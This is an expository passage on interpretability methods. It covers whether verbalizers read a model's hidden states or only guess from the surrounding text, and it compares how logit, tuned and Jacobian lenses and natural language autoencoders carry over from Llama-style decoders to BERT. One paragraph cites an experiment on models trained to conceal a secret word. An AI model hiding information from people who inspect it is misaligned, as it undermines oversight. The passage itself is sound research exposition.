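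Another worry is that the verbalizer might only guess the surrounding text and summarise it. Its early training on summaries makes this plausible. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this possibility with three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. All three received the same text, but the verbalizer produced three different answers, so the difference must have come from the hidden states.

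In that test, the verbalizer worked on modified models without further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that this usually works, but reconstruction became noticeably worse in the largest model tested. A verbalizer may therefore need retraining for new versions of a large model, and retraining is most expensive for large models.

Like probe results, these checks concern what the hidden states contain, not whether the model uses it.

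### Which methods have a BERT counterpart

Researchers can save and patch hidden states in both BERT and Llama, but the lenses and natural language autoencoders are harder to transfer because they depend, to different degrees, on predicting or generating text.

| Method | What it needs | Closest version for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A matrix that turns final hidden states into word scores | Scores for the word at the same position |
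| Tuned lens | A final prediction to match | A lens trained to match predictions of missing words |
| Jacobian lens | Effects on the current and later predictions | None without a new definition |
| Natural language autoencoder | A model that can write descriptions | A separate decoder that describes BERT's hidden states |

The main problem with the logit and tuned lenses is that their results would mean something different in an encoder such as BERT than in a decoder. At the word "bank", a lens on a decoder shows how the prediction of the next word develops across layers. In BERT, the top prediction would probably be "bank" itself, unless the word was masked.

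The Jacobian lens depends more directly on next-token prediction. It measures a hidden state's effects only on the current and later positions, but in BERT a hidden state can also affect earlier ones. Researchers could average the slopes over all positions, but the average would no longer measure what the model is likely to output later. Comparisons between BERT and large decoders must therefore still rely mainly on probes, similarity measures and interventions.
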